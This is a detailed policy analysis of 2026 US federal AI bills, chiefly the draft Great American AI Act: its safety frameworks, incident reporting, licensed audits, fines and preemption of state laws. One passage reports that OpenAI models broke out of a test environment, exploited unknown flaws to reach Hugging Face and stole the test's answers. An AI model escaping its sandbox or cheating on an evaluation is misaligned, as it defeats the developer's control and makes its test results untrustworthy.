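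Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could sue in federal court if the department made no final decision within 180 days. A worker who won would get the job back and double the lost pay. The bill would also stop employers from making workers sign away these rights. Chuck Grassley's office, in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, argues that AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourages employees from going to the government. Twenty-two groups wrote in support of the bill to Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican whose Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee had it. But Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026) showed no action in June 2026, more than a year after the bill reached his committee.

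The third bill would impose the least. On February 26, 2026, Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell reintroduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), S. 3952, with Blackburn and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat. Like H.R. 8516, it would give CAISI a basis in law. According to *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), from Young's office, CAISI would promote voluntary standards and work with the national laboratories to set up places to test AI.

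The legal basis would make CAISI harder for an administration to change or close. The office began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in 2025, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). The Senate sent Young's bill to the Commerce Committee, where Cantwell was the senior Democrat. The bill-tracking site Modern Action still listed it there at the end of August, with an order to reprint the text as the latest action.

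### Why the bills stayed in committee

Congress passed some AI bills that stayed out of the preemption dispute. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers a selection of bills, shows that the House passed three bills in January and February 2026 to help small businesses understand and use AI. One was Collins' bill, which Lieu and Obernolte later put into their package. In January the Senate passed its version of Ocasio-Cortez's bill on sexual deepfakes. Cruz had sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025. It criminalizes publishing sexual images of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove the images within 48 hours of a complaint.

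These were mostly single-purpose bills, and none of them set safety rules for frontier developers. H.R. 8516 was much larger, and its referral to seven committees is the best-documented obstacle it faced. A package like that usually needs several committee chairs to approve their parts or give up jurisdiction over them. But there is no direct evidence that a dispute between committees delayed the bill. The three Senate bills each went to a single committee and did not advance either.

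H.R. 8516 was also only seven weeks old in mid-June, so its lack of progress by then is weak evidence of opposition. Its later record is stronger evidence. LegiScan's *US HB8516* (2026) still showed no further action in September, and the three additional members who had signed on by then were all Democrats. Obernolte remained the only Republican sponsor of a package meant to show that the parties could agree.

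None of these four bills had left committee, so none was waiting for a floor vote that the crowded spring calendar could have delayed. The calendar may have left committees less time for markups, but that would not explain why they found time for some AI bills and not others.

Republican leaders' priorities may have mattered more. Steve Scalise and Brett Guthrie had said publicly that they wanted preemption, which H.R. 8516 would not provide. In the Senate, Cruz could decide whether his committee took up the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, and its mandatory government testing was hard to reconcile with his "light-touch" approach. FedScoop noted that the two senators had proposed it just as Trump was moving away from his predecessor's emphasis on safety. That shift plausibly hurt their bill, but it is a poor explanation for why Young's bill stalled, since that bill relied on voluntary standards and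 had the committee's senior Democrat as a sponsor.

H.R. 8516 may also have had no supporters who urgently needed it to pass. It would have given AI companies research programs and guidance, but no relief from state laws. People who wanted safety rules would have gained whistleblower protection, but developers still would not have had to test their models. Leaving out both provisions may have helped the bill avoid controversy while giving few members a reason to spend time on it.

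Finally, supporters of preemption may have been saving popular bills to attract votes for a larger deal. Obernolte was already working on his own AI package when CNBC reported on Lieu's. The June draft included Young's bill, a version of the whistleblower bill and many of the research and education bills in H.R. 8516, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It also included two of Lieu's bills, although he rejected the draft. If Congress had passed these measures separately, the draft would have had less to offer members who disliked preemption.

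That gives a motive for delay, but there is no evidence that anyone acted on it, and one case suggests the opposite. On June 25, three weeks after the draft came out, a House committee voted 29 to 0 to advance Obernolte's separate bill to create the National AI Research Resource, according to LegiScan, even though both packages included the proposal.

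## The Great American AI Act and its rules for AI developers

Obernolte's other package, which he wrote with Lori Trahan, would give frontier developers many more duties than H.R. 8516. Title I of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would make the largest developers publish safety plans and follow them, report serious incidents and open their records to outside auditors. In exchange, the package would suspend states' power to regulate AI model development for three years. Developers would not need government approval to release a model. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* questions whether disclosure and audits are enough for risks that are so hard to anticipate.

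The other three titles fill about two-thirds of the draft's 269 pages but place few duties on AI developers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the workforce title would fund AI education and have the Labor Department forecast employment in at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI. Employers planning a mass layoff would have to disclose whether AI was a substantial factor and estimate the share of job losses due to AI. The cybersecurity title would extend until 2035 a law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. It would also require large frontier developers to give the maintainers of critical open-source software access to their models for security work. The research title would create the National AI Research Resource, places to test AI systems, and prize competitions.

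### Who is covered, and for which risks

The draft defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue the year before. If they had more than $500 million, the company is a "large frontier developer" and has many more duties.

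The draft adds a $50 million minimum for frontier developers that is not in the state laws it copies, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The minimum exempts small companies, but also well-funded ones that have nothing to sell yet. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a July 2026 commentary from the Canary Institute, gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which has raised more than $3 billion and could train a model above the threshold without having to tell anyone.

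Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". The draft defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage to property. The harm must also come about in one of several ways:

- The model gives someone help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and that help is not publicly available.
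- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out most of the harms that have worried state legislators. For example, it would not cover hiring software that rejected thousands of people because of their race. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the definition is broader than its state models in one respect, because the deaths or damage need not come from a single incident.

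### Safety plans and reports

Within a year of enactment, every large frontier developer would have to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework would describe which abilities the company considers dangerous, how it tests for them, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects its model weights from theft. It would also cover models that the company uses only internally, including the risk that such a model gets around human oversight. The company would review the framework every year and publish its reasons for any significant change within 30 days.

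Congress would leave the risk thresholds to each company, which would write its own rules and be legally required to follow them. This avoids writing the safety practices of 2026 into law, but a company could make its framework easy to satisfy. The Commerce Department could limit that by issuing regulations on the "minimum quality" of the documents and on how companies should assess and reduce risk.

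Smaller frontier developers would not need a framework, but every frontier developer would have to publish a report when releasing a new or substantially changed frontier model. The report would cover the model's intended uses, the restrictions on it, the results of any catastrophic risk assessments, and the role outsiders played in them. Companies could redact trade secrets and security details if they explained why. Knowingly false statements about risk would be illegal.

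The report could come out on the same day as the model, which would give outsiders no time to object. This matters most when a developer publishes the model's weights, because nobody can recall them. The Canary Institute's commentary suggests borrowing from antitrust law, which requires merging companies to notify the government and then wait 30 days.

Frontier developers of both sizes would also have to report "critical safety incidents". These include theft of or tampering with a model's weights, a failure of its safeguards, and loss of control over it, even if nobody is hurt. Developers would have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models.

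If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the deadline would shrink to 24 hours. Trahan's office says in its summary that this urgent report would also go to CAISI, but under the bill text it would go to a law enforcement agency. Read literally, the text also exempts these incidents from the 15-day report, probably because of a drafting mistake, so CAISI might never hear about the worst ones.

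A case from July 2026 gives some idea of how the reporting rules would work. OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. During a test of its abilities, a model with no internet access had found previously unknown security flaws, escaped through OpenAI's network and stolen the answers to the test. According to the Canary Institute's commentary, this would clearly have been a critical safety incident under the Act, but OpenAI would only have had to file a confidential report within 15 days and could have kept using the models. CAISI could also have ordered an extra audit, a power the commentary does not mention when discussing this case.

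### Audits by private organizations

Every large frontier developer would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private auditor licensed by CAISI. The audits would start within a year of enactment and take place every six months. The sponsors chose private auditors because they consider them "inherently more agile than a federal regulator", according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

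The auditor would check whether the company had obeyed the law and followed its own framework. It would also judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, which is much harder. The draft's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks once the safeguards are in place. Suppose a model could speed up the search for new drugs but also slightly raised the chance of an engineered pandemic. Two honest auditors could disagree widely about the size of both the benefit and the risk, and much of the information about the benefits would come from the developer. The Canary Institute's commentary compares the arrangement to the audits of company accounts that Congress required in 2002, after the Enron scandal. It warns that judgments about adequacy tend to become box-ticking if the standard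 sets no minimum.

Auditors could demand unredacted records and access to a company's systems and staff, and would send their findings to CAISI. Within 30 days of an audit, the company would have to tell CAISI what it had done or planned to do about the findings, and attach the auditor's signed opinion on whether that was adequate. If new information undermined a finding, for example because a model had developed an unexpected ability, the auditor would have seven days to report it.

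CAISI could license an auditor only after finding that the auditor was independent of the AI industry and had adequate methods for every category of catastrophic risk. It would have to revoke the license if those methods became obsolete, or if models the auditor had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. Licensed auditors would get broad legal protection. After a catastrophe, victims could sue them only for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. This protection might persuade more firms to become auditors, but it would also remove a reason to be careful, so their diligence would depend heavily on CAISI's willingness to revoke licenses.

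### New powers and money for CAISI

CAISI would keep testing models and writing voluntary standards. It would also license the auditors and write binding rules for audits. It could not fine companies itself, but it would refer violations to the attorney general.

The draft authorizes $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. Trahan's office compares this with a "current $15M appropriation", but FedScoop reported that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. Budget slides from NIST, CAISI's parent agency, list $11 million and a planned increase to $28 million in 2027. The authorized amount is therefore about seven to ten times CAISI's current budget.

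Congress would still have to appropriate the money, although CAISI could charge fees to auditors and large developers. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who joined in releasing the draft, said in the sponsors' announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), that he had begun securing more money for CAISI in the 2027 spending bills. Obernolte has a separate bill on CAISI, H.R. 9363, which would give the office no power to make or enforce rules, according to the Canary Institute's commentary. The bill offers only $20 million a year, but Obernolte believes the office will need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop.

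CAISI's new legal basis would expire three years after enactment, along with the reporting and audit duties, unless Congress renewed them. Because companies would have up to a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors, those two requirements might apply for only about two years, while the block on state laws would last all three.

### Fines and lawsuits

Under the bill text, the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and each day that a violation continues counts as a separate violation. A company that broke two different rules for a day could therefore owe up to $2 million. Press accounts of the maximum differ. Roll Call reported $1 million per day, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) gave $1 million per violation.

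The US attorney general could sue for these fines and ask a court to order a company to comply. State attorneys general who opted into the system could do the same and would be entitled to the incident reports and audits. Trahan's office argues that with several enforcers, "the federal government isn't a single point of failure".

But federal lawsuits would take priority. If the US attorney general sued first, no state could sue the same company over the same violations while the case was pending. If a state sued first, a federal suit would put the state's case on hold. The hold would cover only the violations that both cases share, and it would end if a court dismissed the federal case without deciding it, so the Washington Examiner somewhat overstates the power when it describes it as one to "freeze and override" any state lawsuit. State enforcement would therefore be a better remedy for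 federal inaction than for a federal suit that settled for a small fine.

### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a model with 10^12 parameters, or weights. The training text contains 2 × 10^13 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Engineers estimate the total computation by multiplying parameters by tokens and then by six. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. The total is

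6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations,

which is 20 percent above the draft's threshold. What the company owes then depends on its revenue in the previous year.

| Duty | $2 billion in revenue | $200 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Yes | No |
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
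| Hire a licensed auditor | Yes | No |

The smaller company's release report might contain little about danger. It would have to include the results of any risk assessments made under the company's framework, but a company of that size would not be required to have a framework.

Suppose thieves copy the model's weights. The company discovers the theft on March 1 and should report it by March 16, but doesn't do so until March 26, ten days late. Each late day is a separate violation, so the maximum fine is $10 million. That is 5 percent of the smaller company's annual revenue and 0.5 percent of the larger one's. If the limit were $1 million for the whole delay, neither company would have much reason to hurry once it had missed the deadline.

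Even daily fines may not worry the biggest developers. In a commentary, the Canary Institute calculates that a company with $30 billion in revenue could break one rule for a full year and owe at most $365 million, a little over 1 percent of its revenue. The institute suggests a daily maximum of $1 million or 0.1 percent of annual revenue, whichever is greater.

### The case for a federal regulator

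Legislators in California, New York and Illinois had already passed similar rules, so some critics concluded that the draft would add little. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, disagrees. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he argues that only the federal government has the capacity to run such a regime well.

Bullock thinks AI could have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If it does, the government may need to regulate it heavily. He doubts that states could do this, because they have far less money and expertise, and because the Constitution leaves national security to Washington. Agencies cannot learn to regulate a complex technology in a few months, so he wants the federal government to start before an emergency. In April, *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026) had made a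 broader case for avoiding overregulation in the short term while building the government's ability to act later.

Bullock cites the events of June 12 as an example of what happens without such preparation. Worried about hacking, the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone. Bullock objects that officials had to improvise, using powers that Congress never designed for AI, and that Anthropic got no due process. He takes no position on whether the model was dangerous enough to justify the restriction.

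Bullock also compares the draft with the Illinois bill, which requires audits but gives no state agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Under the Illinois bill, companies would choose and pay their auditors, and he expects auditors to compete for business by being lenient. Under the draft, companies would still hire the auditors, but CAISI could set rules on conflicts of interest and take away an auditor's license.

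Elon Musk's company xAI has complied with California's law by publishing a safety framework that Bullock calls "barebones", and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could set a minimum standard for these frameworks.

These advantages depend on officials who want to use their powers. Bullock concedes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who would appoint CAISI's director, has generally been skeptical of concerns about AI safety. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, doubts that the government would have the staff. He told the Washington Examiner that without federal workers to enforce them, the rules are "just words on paper". The draft would let CAISI hire technical experts at higher pay than the normal civil service scale, but that would help only if Congress provided the money.

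Bullock replies that even if the Commerce Department did little at first, the legal powers would be in place when a president wanted them. The expiry date makes this less convincing, because if nobody used the powers in the first three years, Congress would have to renew them with little evidence that they were useful.

The capacity argument is a persuasive reason for federal rules, particularly on audits, but a weaker reason to block state rules, which could stay in force while CAISI learned its job. Bullock himself thinks the draft as written would do more harm than good because it would block too many state laws.

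### Bad audits and narrow protection for whistleblowers

Bullock also has two objections to the federal rules themselves. The first is that they don't make clear what happens if an auditor finds a company's safeguards inadequate. Under the bill text, a company could be fined for failing to hire an auditor, denying it access, not keeping records, or failing to file an honest report after the audit, but the bill does not list a fine for leaving a dangerous weakness unfixed. After each audit, the company must tell the auditor what corrective action it has taken, "if any".

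Other parts of the draft partly fill this gap. A company that violated its own framework could be fined, but a company with a weak framework could avoid these fines by following it. CAISI must also write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and might use them to force companies to fix problems. Bullock doubts that this use of the rules would survive in court, because judges have become skeptical of agencies that read broad powers into general language. He would prefer Congress to write the remedy into the law.

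Public pressure would not help much either, because the draft exempts audit reports from freedom of information requests and CAISI would publish only summaries that combine the results of many audits. A company that ignored an auditor's warning might have more to fear from ordinary lawsuits, which the draft preserves. If its model later hurt people, their lawyers could try to obtain the audit as evidence.

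Another provision may also hinder enforcement. Like H.R. 8516, the draft bars any government from regulating companies with information they give CAISI under its general duties. Under the draft, those duties include running the audit system, so a developer could argue that regulators may not use its audit reports against it. If that argument succeeded, it would defeat much of the purpose of the audits. The sponsors are very unlikely to have intended this, since a separate clause tells CAISI to refer problems from the audits for enforcement.

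The second objection concerns whistleblowers. The draft includes a version of Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, with much the same remedies for workers whose employers punish them for reporting an "AI violation". The protection covers former employees and contractors. The Canary Institute praises the clause in its commentary, partly because it has no expiry date and applies to the whole industry, including developers too small to be subject to the other duties.

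However, the draft defines an AI violation as a breach of federal law, while Grassley's bill also covers serious dangers. An engineer could safely report that a large developer was ignoring its published framework, because the draft makes that illegal. But if the company followed its framework and the engineer found a danger the framework didn't cover, the engineer could be fired for reporting it. Bullock regards Grassley's bill as the gold standard. He adds that California and other states already protect workers who report illegal conduct, so the federal clause would add little. It would add even less after three years, when the reporting and audit duties expire and companies have fewer federal rules to break.

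The engineer might also rely on the clause's protection for "any other lawful disclosure" under a section of civil service law that covers substantial dangers to public health or safety. But Congress wrote that section for government employees, and a court might refuse to extend it to a private company. An explicit sentence in the draft would settle the question.

Both problems look fixable. Bullock says Trahan's office has signaled that it might be willing to address them in a later version, and that doing so would significantly improve his opinion of the bill.

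### Trade secrets and missing auditors

Industry had the opposite complaint about the audits. NetChoice, a technology trade group, welcomed the draft overall, but its policy director, Patrick Hedger, objected to an "aggressive auditing regime" and to data sharing that could expose trade secrets and private records. The concern about data sharing is reasonable because only a few companies build frontier models, so the same auditor might see the unredacted records of several competitors. Any state attorney general who opted in could also receive the audit reports, which would increase the risk of leaks.

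The draft would let a developer limit an auditor's access to protect trade secrets, as long as the limits were reasonable and narrow and the auditor's report described any that mattered. It would also require CAISI to set up a secure way to handle the reports. The auditors' immunity covers only losses from a catastrophe, so a developer could presumably still sue an auditor that leaked its secrets. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, told the Washington Examiner that not relying on the auditors would be riskier. Neither he nor Hedger offered evidence of how often audits in other industries expose secrets.

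A more practical problem is that the auditing profession barely exists. Testifying against the Illinois bill in May, NetChoice (2026) told lawmakers that there were no recognized standards, certified auditors or established methods for auditing the safety of frontier models. Under the draft, CAISI would create the standards and license the auditors, which is a better solution than Illinois could offer, but it would have little time. The Commerce Department would have 60 days to establish the new CAISI and another three months to appoint a director. That would leave about seven months to propose rules, consider public comments, finish the rules and license the first auditors. If CAISI missed the deadline, large developers would be breaking the law by failing to hire auditors it had not yet licensed, and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

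## Which state laws the Great American AI Act would block

Section 121 of the U.S. House text, which takes up less than three of the draft's 269 pages, would prohibit state and local governments from acting to "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The words "continue in effect" extend the ban to existing state laws. The ban would begin as soon as the Act became law and end three years later unless Congress renewed it.

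Commentators disagree about how much this would block. Bullock, who admires the draft's federal rules, calls its preemption "sweeping". *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to him on Substack, calls it "extremely narrow" and argues that his description leaves out a word.

### What counts as development

The draft defines development as what a developer does to a model before deploying it, including choosing the goals of training, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe or capable enough to release. Anyone who fine-tunes an existing model becomes the developer of the new version, so a hospital that fine-tuned a free model on its own X-rays would be a developer.

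The federal duties in the draft apply only to companies that train frontier models, but the ban on state laws covers "any" model. The draft defines a model as a set of weights that a machine learning process has calculated from training data. That definition would include a small program that predicts which tenants will pay their rent. States could not enforce rules on how companies train such programs, and no federal rules would replace them.

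Under Section 121, deployment begins when a developer makes the model available for use, copying or combination with other software, and the section doesn't require that a third party receive it. The draft's separate definition for frontier developers' duties does require a third party, as does California's SB 53 in the text that Counsel Stack reproduces. A company that gave a new model to its own engineers would therefore arguably have deployed it under Section 121, and states could then regulate what the engineers did with it. The drafters may not have intended this, but a court could treat the difference between the draft's two definitions as deliberate.

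Section 121 has four exceptions. States could keep laws of general applicability, and they could regulate activities that occur "upon or after the deployment" of a model, including how companies distribute, offer or use AI products. They could also exercise the powers the Act gives them, such as suing developers for breaking the federal rules.

The remaining exception preserves remedies under the common law, which judges develop through their decisions. If a chatbot encouraged a teenager to attempt suicide, the family could still sue the developer for negligence, and a jury could award damages if it found that the company had trained the model carelessly. But the state legislature could not turn the jury's standard into a statute for AI developers. The exception also might not cover a new right to sue created by a legislature, because it mentions only the common law.

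Section 121 is much narrower than the House moratorium of 2025, which would have stopped a state from enforcing an AI-specific rule on how landlords use tenant-screening software. Section 121 would allow that rule and block only rules on how companies build the software's model.

### Judging a law by its wording or its effect

Some state laws that regulate a finished product also force its maker to build it differently. Suppose a state bans companies from offering minors a chatbot that flirts with them. The ban doesn't mention training, but a developer might have to retrain its model to comply. Whether Section 121 would block the ban depends on whether a court judges it by its text or by its practical effect.

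According to Bullock, no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so there is no firm precedent for interpreting it. The closest wording he finds is in the CAN-SPAM Act, the federal law on junk email, which displaces state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email. Courts applying that clause look at the text of the state law, so a law that never mentions email is not preempted, even if it affects people who send a lot of it.

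"Relating to", by contrast, is one of the broadest phrases in preemption law. It can displace any state law that refers to the federal subject or has a connection with it. Congress used the phrase when it deregulated the airlines in 1978, but applied it to a narrow subject, the airlines' "rates, routes, or services". LawAI, the institute where Bullock works, points out that the vast majority of state laws on airplanes survived. A preemption clause's reach therefore depends on its subject as well as its verb. Section 121 has a fairly narrow verb but a broad subject, the development of every AI model.

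Bullock expects judges to look at the effect of state laws. His main authority is the Supreme Court's 2012 decision in *National Meat Association v. Harris*. Federal law barred states from adding to federal rules on how slaughterhouses operate. California nevertheless barred slaughterhouses from processing pigs that could no longer walk, and it banned the sale of their meat. (Bullock describes the law as one about inhumanely raised pigs, which is a different dispute.) The state's defenders argued that the sales ban regulated meat sales, not how slaughterhouses operate. The justices unanimously rejected this argument because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". Otherwise, they reasoned, a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in violation of it.

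The Court had taken a similar view of the Clean Air Act in 2004. That law bars states from setting emission standards for new vehicles. Officials in the Los Angeles area had required operators of large fleets to buy low-emission vehicles, and the Court held that a rule for buyers could also count as an emission standard.

Bullock concludes from cases like these that Section 121 would probably block any state law that in practice mainly regulates development, or that companies could realistically obey only by changing how they develop models. This would be true even if the state wrote the law as a rule about deployment.

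There is good reason to doubt that courts would go that far. Bullock concedes that the statutes in his examples have broader wording. Courts would have to give the word "specifically" some effect, and according to the section's opening findings, its purpose is to preempt state regulation "specifically targeting" model development. A law aimed at flirtatious chatbots does not obviously target training.

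A bigger problem with the slaughterhouse comparison is that the meat law had no exception for sales, whereas Section 121 expressly protects state laws on "distribution, offering, or use". The Supreme Court has sometimes read such exceptions literally. In 2011 it upheld an Arizona law that suspended the business licenses of employers who knowingly hired unauthorized immigrants. Federal law barred states from punishing those employers except through "licensing and similar laws". The majority held that Arizona's law fit the exception, even though losing a license can hurt a business more than a fine.

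The draft also distinguishes a model from the products that contain it. A chatbot company can check users' ages, filter the chatbot's answers or end a conversation without changing the model's weights. If those measures are enough to comply with a state law, the law does not regulate model development, even in practice.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which also opposed preemption in the 2025 defense bill, thinks this distinction will not work. ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) concedes that dividing development from deployment has "some intuitive appeal" but argues that all the core safety work, such as fixing a biased or dangerous model, happens in development. That is too strong, since filters and age checks are also safety work, but some faults are hard to filter out. For example, if a hiring model has learned to score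 older applicants lower, the employer may be unable to correct its scores without retraining it.

A court would probably take a position between the two approaches. It could hardly let a state ban the sale of models that had not passed the state's own tests before release, because Section 121 would then block almost nothing. It would have much less reason to strike down a law that sets a standard for the finished product and lets the company decide how to meet it.

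### Eight state laws under both tests

The table applies each test to eight laws. The verdicts on wording are inferences from the draft and each law's subject. The verdicts on effect follow Bullock where he gives one and otherwise apply his test. The last column gives the published readings, some of which rest on an unstated test.

| State law | Judged by wording | Judged by effect | Published readings |
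|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, frontier safety | Blocked | Blocked | Trahan's office: "federalized". DLA Piper: could be blocked |
| New York RAISE Act, frontier safety | Blocked | Blocked | Trahan's office: "federalized". DLA Piper: could be blocked |
| Illinois SB 315, frontier safety and audits | Blocked | Blocked | Trahan's office: "federalized". Washington Examiner: spared |
| California AB 2013, summaries of training data | Uncertain | Blocked | Trahan's office and Bullock: blocked |
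| California SB 942, watermarks | Spared | Uncertain | Trahan's office: blocked in part |
| Texas TRAIGA, bans on certain harmful systems | Blocked | Blocked | Bullock: blocked |
| Colorado SB 189, automated decisions | Uncertain | Blocked | Bullock: blocked |
| Idaho's chatbot law | Spared | Uncertain | Bullock: uncertain. DLA Piper, on chatbot laws in general: spared |

The frontier safety laws are the easiest to classify. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or started to, and it governs how the largest of these companies manage catastrophic risk. The Act would block most of SB 53 under either test, and the New York and Illinois laws are similar.

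AB 2013 requires developers to post summaries of their training data. The sponsors clearly want to block the law, and the summaries cover part of development, although on its face the law regulates what companies publish, and they can comply without changing how they train their models. Trahan's office objects that AB 2013 has no size threshold, so startups and volunteers who share models freely have to comply along with the largest companies.

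The sponsors' view of SB 942 is more surprising, because Trahan's office lists the law as partly preempted. The law makes AI companies with more than a million monthly users watermark the images, audio and video that their products generate. The exception for later activities would seem to protect it, since those products generate content for users only after deployment. Companies can also add some kinds of watermark with separate software, without changing the model. If the sponsors think Section 121 would block a rule about a product's output, they are reading it at least as broadly as Bullock does. Judges would not have to follow a congresswoman's list of questions and answers, but a company challenging a state law would quote it.

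Texas's TRAIGA bans, among other things, developing an AI system with intent to produce child sexual abuse material. This ban would probably be blocked under either test because it regulates developing a system, although the state could argue that a "system" is not a "model". Trahan's office says the draft would preserve laws on child sexual abuse material. That is true of general criminal laws, under which Texas could still prosecute someone who made the material with AI. But Texas could not use a law written specifically for AI developers to punish someone for building the tool. If the state also banned distributing such a tool, that ban would probably survive.

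Bullock is almost certain that Section 121 would block Colorado's SB 189, but he doesn't explain which of its provisions he means. Any duties the law places on employers or lenders who use automated systems should fall under the exception for use. Duties on the companies that build the systems are more likely to be blocked. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that many state laws mix the two, for instance by requiring risk assessments before the release of software that employers will use. A court might have to review such a law provision by provision.

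Bullock also expects the draft to block some of California's privacy regulations on automated decisions. Trahan's office, however, lists consumer privacy among the areas where general laws would still apply. Both claims are plausible because the regulations are part of a general privacy law but contain rules written for automated systems.

Idaho's law is one of many that regulate the "operators" of chatbots to protect children. DLA Piper considers laws on chatbots and companion bots safe from being blocked. Bullock is less sure, because companies might be unable to meet some of the requirements without changing how they train or fine-tune their models. The Future of Privacy Forum sees the same difficulty. Whether the act would block these laws may depend on technical evidence about whether filters work well enough to meet the requirements, which could change as the products do.

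### What "federalized" means for the frontier laws

Trahan's office said that the draft Great American AI Act would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which it listed separately from the laws that the draft would "preempt". Early coverage could easily have led readers to think that these frontier laws would survive. The Washington Examiner listed several state measures, including Illinois SB 315, a New York law on AI in advertising, and California's laws on chatbots and deepfake pornography, and reported that the act "would not override those laws".

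As Roll Call noticed when the draft came out, the bill text does not support the distinction between "federalizing" the frontier laws, which means replacing them with similar federal rules, and blocking AB 2013 without requiring anyone to publish a summary of training data. Section 121 has "Federalization" in its heading, but it only forbids states to make or enforce certain laws, and none of its exceptions mentions the frontier laws. If Congress passed the draft, states could not enforce the main parts of the frontier laws for three years.

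The Washington Examiner is therefore wrong about SB 315 but probably right about the advertising and deepfake pornography laws, which deal with the use of AI.

State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules, but not the blocked parts of their own states' laws. The federal and state rules also set different deadlines. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while the draft usually gives them 15 days.

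Small parts of the state laws might survive. A duty to report an accident involving a released model applies after deployment, and a ban on punishing whistleblowers regulates employment more than training. If a court separated these provisions from the rest, developers would have to comply with them alongside the federal rules, the duplication the sponsors wanted to avoid.

The bill would also leave a gap of up to a year, because states would immediately lose their power to enforce the frontier laws, while the federal duty to publish a safety framework would take effect later. In the meantime, a company that had published a framework only because California required one could take it down. The drafters could close the gap by delaying the block until the federal duties began.

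### A ceiling on state rules

Brad Carson, the president of ARI and a former Democratic congressman, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the existing floor of state legislation into "a federal ceiling". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, made the same objection in the Washington Examiner.

"Ceiling" is accurate for frontier safety, where Section 121 would even stop a state from passing an exact copy of the federal rules. For smaller models, the draft is closer to a moratorium, because it would ban state rules on development without setting federal ones. States would remain free to regulate deployment, so "ceiling" is the wrong word there. Haworth's further claim that the draft trades away child safety and civil rights laws "for nothing in return" is too strong. General civil rights laws and many child safety laws would survive, and the largest developers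 would have to hire auditors in every state, not only in Illinois.

More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states objected in an open letter that the draft would override state laws on AI development without a federal framework "to replace current state protections", according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). Their objection is wrong about the three frontier laws but right about AB 2013. It may also be right about Colorado's law, since the draft does not mention discrimination or bias by AI models, as Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC*.

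Bullock worries most that the act would block laws states have not written yet. He sees the frontier laws of 2025 and 2026 as a foundation and expects legislatures to pass stronger ones as models become more capable and their risks harder to deny. If Congress had passed the draft in late 2026, no state could have responded to a new danger in model development until late 2029. Congress could have responded, but it has had much more trouble passing AI laws than the states have.

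The sponsors first answer that the block would be temporary. According to Trahan's office, the three-year limit would force Congress "to remain engaged", since members would have to review the technology and the court cases before renewing the law. If Congress did nothing, the states would get their powers back. They could presumably enforce their old laws again, because the draft would suspend those laws without repealing them.

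A temporary block might not stay temporary. In 1998 Congress imposed a three-year moratorium on state taxes on internet access, then renewed it several times and made it permanent in 2016. However, political objections have held up a long-term renewal of the cybersecurity law that the June draft would extend to 2035. The federal safety rules would expire on the same day as the block, so their supporters would have a strong reason to vote to renew both, even if they disliked the block.

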